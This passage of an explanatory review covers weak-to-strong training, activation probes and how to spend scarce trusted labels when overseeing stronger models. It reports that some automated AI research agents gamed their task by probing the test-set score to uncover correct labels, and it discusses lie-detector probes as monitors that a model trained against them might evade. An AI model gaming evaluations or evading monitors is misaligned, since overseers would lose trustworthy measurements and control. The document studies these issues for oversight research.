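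EleutherAI also got negative results from methods other than probes. Relabelling the data with the fine-tuned student and training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent gain. The confidence loss beat the usual loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. EleutherAI concludes that plain weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything these models know about the tasks. That would fit the pretraining argument, though it notes that larger models may behave differently.

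Filtering might work better with other information. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's activations, instead of the student's, to judge which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be correct.

### Predicting the gain from activations

A team may want to know in advance whether a particular supervisor will teach a particular student well. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a measure that needs only the activations of both models. Let $y$ be the list of correct labels, $P_w$ the operation that keeps the part of a list that the supervisor can learn, and $P_s$ the same operation for the student. In simplified form, the supervisor's labels are $P_w y$, the student learns $P_s P_w y$, and a student with correct labels would learn $P_s y$. The difference is

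$$P_s(I - P_w)\,y,$$

where $I$ leaves a list unchanged. This is the part of the answer that the supervisor misses and the student could have learned. Since $y$ is unknown, the researchers compute the largest factor by which $P_s(I-P_w)$ can stretch any list. A small value means that weak labels cost the student little.

They tested the measure in three settings, each with one student and many supervisors:

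- 150 small networks supervised a linear layer on a frozen model that predicts properties of molecules
- 22 text-embedding models supervised a linear classifier on a stronger, frozen embedding model
- 28 small language models supervised Qwen-7B, with all of its weights fine-tuned

The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three, and it was a better predictor than the supervisor's size. Among the language models with smaller activations, size barely predicted how well the student would do, while the measure still predicted it well. The measure works for both frozen and fine-tuned students, which suggests that the pretrained representations matter a great deal for both.

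The measure is less useful when the supervisors are people, because nobody can compute $P_w$ for a human reviewer. It also assumes that the supervisor learned from correct labels, so it can't reveal a misconception already in the supervisor's training data.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of weak-to-strong probe in *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on a small model's representation of a question to predict whether a stronger model would answer it correctly, using 15 small models, two stronger ones and six benchmarks. With Llama 3 8B as the small model, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, but only 0.643 on the broader MMLU test.

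These probes transferred poorly between datasets and did worse on questions that needed more reasoning. They also needed labels showing which of the strong model's answers were right. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend them for questions similar to those in the training data. A code-review team could use such a probe to decide which programs to check first, but only for kinds of programs that someone had already been able to judge.

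### Automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the same problem of improving weak-to-strong training. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, which had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

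Five of the agents' methods show how they used the strong model.

| Method | PGR | Taken from the strong model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | Activations and answers | Favour examples where a CCS probe agrees with the weak label, then make the answers more consistent |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Answer probabilities | Correct the weak labels |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Activations | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the activations |
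| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Nothing | Start with the labels the supervisor is most confident about |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Predictions and training loss | Soften labels from which the model learns little |

Only two of the five methods used activations, and both used them to choose training examples. All five then fine-tuned the strong model, which gave the final answers. Wen and colleagues don't describe the winning method, which reached 0.97, so we can't tell whether it used activations.

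The CCS method trains a probe without labels at each layer, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and uses the weak labels to choose its sign. After fine-tuning on the selected examples, it makes small random changes to the adapter weights and moves towards those that make the answers confident, and consistent when the two chatbot replies are swapped. Finally, it combines 16 models trained in this way. Without a test that removes the probe, we can't tell how much of the 0.93 came from the direction.

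The EM method needs no direction. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor picks the better answer 70% of the time on such examples, the corrected probability for A is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63.$$

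If the supervisor were only guessing, the probability would stay at 0.8.

Selecting examples by their activations worked here but not for EleutherAI. The models and data differed, and overlap density combines several signals and discards half of the examples instead of a tenth. Unlike a team with weak oversight, the agents could also submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which depends on the correct labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set.

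Some agents exploited this by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. However, correct labels had still guided the search that produced the remaining methods.

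The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on other tasks, changing only their settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's answers before any training, which were much weaker for code.

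The EM method also failed to help at production scale. On Claude Sonnet 4, with helpfulness preferences, its best version improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to asking the model for a forced choice between A and B, which gave preferences too weak to correct many labels. They haven't reported a production test of the 0.97 method.

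## Spending a small number of trusted labels

Anthropic's automated researchers could check their ideas against correct labels, and most experiments on directions also use some, often just to choose settings. A team with weak oversight has to pay for each correct label, so it needs to know how many labels each choice requires, and whether to spend the rest of its budget on a few trusted labels or many weak ones.

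### Where clean labels enter

Averaging activations is simple, but a team that uses a direction still has to choose:

- which examples or pairs to compare
- which layer to use
- which end of the direction means "safe"
- where to put a probe's threshold
- how strongly to steer
- how many directions to use, if more than one

Researchers usually use clean labels to choose some of a direction's settings, such as its layer, sign or strength. Anderson and colleagues tuned the steering strength on the uncorrupted vector and took the best layer for each behaviour from earlier work. Canavan and colleagues used measured performance to choose the layer and the sign, even for probes trained without labels. Uppaal and colleagues had to choose how many singular vectors to remove. Fine-tuning can also depend on clean labels for its settings, since Mallen and Belrose tuned their learning rates on correct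 labels.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the training data. The probes that Jayabahu trained only on conversations with allies failed at the final layer but worked at earlier ones. Jayabahu couldn't have worked out which layer to trust from those conversations alone.

If the errors in noisy labels are random, enough of those labels can be used to choose the layer and the direction's sign. If the errors are systematic, the layer that best predicts the reviewers' mistakes may look like the best one, and only trusted labels can correct that.

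### How many labels each choice takes

Choosing the sign takes few labels. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of programs with the correct sign, and so on 20% with the wrong one. A team labels nine programs and keeps the sign that gets more of them right. It chooses wrongly only if the correct sign is right on four or fewer, which has a 2% chance of happening. If the probe is only 60% accurate, the team needs about 65 labels to reduce that risk to 5%.

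Comparing two probes takes many more. Let $\delta$ be the difference in their accuracy and $d$ the share of programs on which exactly one of them is right. Score a program $+1$ if only the better probe is right, $-1$ if only the other one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score is $\delta$ and the variance is $d-\delta^2$. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level, $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

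$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

If the two probes' accuracies differ by five percentage points and the probes disagree on 15% of programs, this gives about 460 labels. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are 80% and 85%, they disagree on 29% of programs, and the number of labels rises to about 900.

A team that only wants to pick the better probe can accept more risk of error. With 100 labels and 15% disagreement between the probes, it would pick correctly about 90% of the time. But the winning probe's score on those labels tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose probes on 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. The best of them on 50 labelled programs would score about 91% on average. In practice, probes on different layers share many errors, so the overstatement is smaller, but the team still needs fresh labels to measure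 the accuracy of the probe it chose.

Setting a threshold with few false alarms also takes many trusted labels. If a probe flags none of 300 safe programs, its false-alarm rate could still be 1%, since a probe with that rate would flag none of them about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) describes a probe trained to detect deceptive answers, with about 300 examples for setting its threshold. At the strictest setting these examples could support, the probe still caught 50% to 60% of the lies, and distinguishing stricter settings would have taken thousands of examples.

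A team could tell a direction for truth from a direction for belief with very few labels, if it labels programs on which probes for the two disagree. Suppose the probes disagree on 5% of programs, and the truth probe is right on 80% of those. Labelling nine of the disagreements would then identify the truth probe with 98% probability, by the same calculation as for the sign. If the team labelled programs at random, it would need about 180 labels to get nine disagreements. But each of the nine may require an expert, a long investigation or a full set of tests, since reviewers often get these programs wrong.

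### Many weak labels or a few trusted ones

Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a labelling budget between trusted and weak labels. They priced a trusted label at \$1 and a weak one at \$0.10, in an invented currency because real expert labels can cost far more. As in EleutherAI's comparison, Qwen-1.5 0.5B supplied the weak labels for Llama-3 8B. They fine-tuned Llama on the weak labels first and then on the trusted ones, and counted the examples used to decide when to stop training towards the budget.

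The table gives the best average accuracy on three question-answering datasets for each budget. The last row gives the share of weak labels in the best mixture for plain fine-tuning.

| Method | \$17 | \$65 | \$257 | \$1,025 | \$4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on weak, then trusted labels | 60% | 70% | 77% | 82% | 87% |
| The same, with two examples in each prompt | 63% | 75% | 77% | 84% | 88% |
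| The same, with the confidence loss | 59% | 69% | 76% | 82% | 86% |
| The same, with trusted labels where the model is unsure | 60% | 70% | 79% | 82% | 87% |
| Examples in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Weak share of labels | 100% | 100% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

With a small budget, it was best to buy only weak labels, because a few dozen trusted ones weren't enough to train on. With a medium budget a mixture was best, and with a large one it was best to buy only trusted labels. The shares in the table are shares of the labels, not of the money spent. A team that spent \$257 on a mixture with 90% weak labels would get about 1,220 weak labels for \$122 and 135 trusted ones for \$135. If it spent \$1,025 on a mixture with 30% weak labels, the weak ones would cost only about \$42.

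Buying trusted labels where the model was least sure gave a two-point gain at \$257, which is within the margin of error. It also forces the experts to wait until the first stage of training is over. Whether the two examples in the prompt were labeled correctly hardly mattered, so weak labels were good enough for them.

Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. On MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 labels did not reliably elicit Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but the same numbers elicited most of the 70B version's knowledge. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten labels, although its earlier training as a chatbot may have made the task unusually easy for it.

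### What the budget might look like for a probe

Mallen and Belrose didn't train probes, but the earlier calculation for the difference of means suggests a different pattern. If a share $r$ of the labels is wrong at random, each label is worth $(1-2r)^2$ of a correct one for estimating the direction. At a tenth of the price, weak labels are then the better buy whenever

$$10\,(1-2r)^2 > 1,$$

which means whenever fewer than about 34% are wrong. This holds for any budget. At 30% errors, a dollar still buys as much information in weak labels as \$1.60 does in trusted ones. The team would need trusted labels only for the threshold and a final check.

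Small models' errors are mostly systematic. With such errors, the pattern would probably look more like the one for fine-tuning. Extra weak labels don't correct the direction, so trusted labels become more valuable as the budget grows.

To test this, researchers would have to fit a difference of means, a logistic probe and a fine-tuned model to the same mixtures of labels. Each method's count of trusted labels would need to include those used to choose layers, signs, thresholds and training settings. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the examples that the supervisor mislabels. A second run with the same number of errors, placed at random, would show how much the kind of error matters.

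### Easy labels for hard questions

Another way to save money is to buy trusted labels only for easy examples. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school and college science, general knowledge and mathematical word problems. They defined difficulty in several ways, including school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their measure compares three accuracies on hard questions:

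$$\frac{\text{trained on easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard} - \text{untrained}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right without examples, 60% after training on hard ones and 58% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions then produces a gain of 8 percentage points, which is 0.8 of the 10-point gain from training on hard ones.

With eight to ten easy examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B recovered 70% to 100% of the gap on every measure of difficulty. Results were broadly similar for linear probes and for fine-tuning with adapters, each trained on 160 examples, though fine-tuning on easy word problems carried over less well to hard ones. Hase and colleagues think the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, which is an assumption behind both the pointing and pretraining arguments. Very simple prompts in the same format didn't work as well, so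 the models were learning more than the format.

In the cost comparison, when a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, probes trained on easy labels were usually more accurate on hard questions than probes trained on hard labels for the same total cost. Hase and colleagues also simulated labelling errors, with twice the error rate on college questions as on high-school ones. High-school labels gave the better probe once the error rates reached 10% for high school and 20% for college. A two-to-one ratio of error rates is plausible, since they cite an estimated expert accuracy of 89.8% on MMLU and at most 72% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

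Very easy examples were less useful. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples in the prompt recovered 74% of the gap, while third-grade examples recovered 57%. People had reliably answered all the test questions, so the results may not extend to questions that nobody can label. Easy labels also can't show whether a probe has learned the truth or people's beliefs.

### Truth probes trained on simple statements

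Truth probes often have to transfer to a different task, not just to harder questions of the same kind. *The Geometry of Truth* reported that directions found on simple statements carry over to other datasets. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording could explain this by training a classifier on the words alone. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the classifier was 49% accurate on Spanish–English translations, no better than guessing. The published probes reached 97%, so wording can't explain that transfer.

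In other cases, probes transfer poorly. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts worked on other tasks of factual recall but did much worse on most tasks that required counting facts. On at least one of these counting tasks, true and false statements were still linearly separable, but the direction learned from simple facts didn't separate them well. Probes trained on sums with one operation also got worse as the sums became longer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes generally fail on new tasks, with exceptions where the probes for two tasks rely on many of the same activation entries.

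*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the model matters more than the probe. It trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated versions, across models of increasing ability. However, it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, and that threshold is far too low for a code reviewer. Canavan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that truth probes can transfer from simple statements to harder multiple-choice questions.

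Training a probe on more kinds of easy statement doesn't necessarily help. In preliminary tests on word problems with distracting features, Canavan and colleagues found that a probe trained only on number comparisons did about as well as one trained on several datasets. A code-review team would probably do better with easy programs than with number comparisons, since Hase and colleagues mostly took their easy and hard questions from the same dataset. The team would still need some trusted labels on hard programs to check this.

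### A probe as a second opinion

A probe helps a reviewer most when the two make different mistakes. If each is right on 80% of programs and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of programs and are right on 94% of those. The reviewer could pass the other 32% to an expert. If the probe has learned all of the reviewer's mistakes, the two always agree and are still right only 80% of the time. A probe meant as a second opinion should therefore learn from trusted labels, or at least from labels by people other than the reviewer.

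Even an independent opinion can be hard to use. Recchia and colleagues stress that it is difficult to help people who can already see an AI's answer and know it is usually, but not always, correct. A probe's output would put reviewers in the same position. No published study seems to have tested whether probes make human reviewers more accurate.

The evidence is better for AI judges, language models that evaluate other models' answers. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on a judge's activations to estimate the probability that its verdict was right. The table shows the average gap between estimated confidence and accuracy with Llama 70B as the judge. If verdicts with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time, their gap would be 0.20.

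| Source of the confidence estimate | Correctness, familiar data | JudgeBench, new data | RewardBench, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge states its confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten repeated verdicts | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe needed about a tenth of the computation of repeated verdicts. It did worse on RewardBench, an easier test on which judges are usually right, because its estimates were too cautious. When the estimates are used to decide which verdicts a person should check, too much caution takes more time but is safer than overconfidence.

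Radharapu and colleagues trained their probe on thousands of the judge's verdicts whose correctness they knew, and used more labelled data to choose which layer the probe reads. For some of the data, "correct" meant matching a human preference. On that data, the probe learns to predict when the judge will disagree with people, which is the wrong target if people share a mistake.

### A filter before expert review

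Developers can also use a probe to choose which items an expert reviews. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. On realistic data from other sources, the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models used as monitors. Because the model already computes the activations when it runs, a probe can check every item with little extra computation and pass on only those it flags. But developers have to choose the concepts in advance, so the probe may miss problems nobody anticipated.

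Cundy and Gleave work out how many expert labels such a filter needs. Let $f$ be the share of answers that are deceptive, $k$ the number of deceptive examples needed to train the probe and $N$ the number of answers to check. The total is

$$\frac{k}{f} + N\big(\text{TPR}\cdot f + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-f)\big),$$

where TPR is the share of deceptive answers the probe flags and FPR the share of honest ones. The first term is the cost of finding training examples by checking answers at random, and the second is the cost of reviewing everything the probe flags.

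Take 120,000 answers, of which 10% are deceptive, and a probe that catches 80% of those.

| Deceptive training examples | False-alarm rate | Labels to find them | Labels to review flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1% | 30,000 | 10,680 | 40,680 |
| 300 | 5% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |

The less accurate probe needs fewer labels overall because deceptive examples are rare. Checking 18,000 answers at random would catch only 15% of the deceptive ones, compared with the probe's 80%. If only 1% of programs were malicious, finding 300 malicious ones would take 30,000 labels. A team might then settle for a handful of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that a handful could be enough for simple concepts.

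*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested such a filter on models with up to 405 billion weights. It simulated a cheap labeller who preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, and an expert who judged the flagged answers and usually preferred the truth. The cheap labeller's error was severe and systematic, but the probe learned from correct labels. When the probe caught 99% of lies in the labelled data, 14% of the largest trained model's answers were still undetected lies, compared with 34% for a model with one billion weights. Rejecting every flagged answer without expert review worked about as well, so the trusted labels could be saved for training the probe.

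The filter became much less practical when the probe's training data didn't match the data it had to check. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some probes on 612 simple facts and others on a different set of honesty tests. With Llama models, both kinds transferred reasonably well but raised more false alarms than probes trained on the task itself. With Qwen models, probes trained on the honesty tests flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. If 10% of answers are deceptive and the probe catches 90% of them, a 30% false-alarm rate means experts must review 36% of all answers, only a quarter of which are deceptive. With a 3% false-alarm rate, they would review about 12% of answers, and about three quarters of those would be deceptive.

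Even a change in which model wrote the answers caused many false alarms. When set to catch nearly all lies, probes trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers written by an 8B model. A code-review team should therefore collect at least some of its trusted labels on programs written by the model it wants to check.

A developer could also use the probe's score directly as a training signal, but the probe may stop working on a model trained against it.
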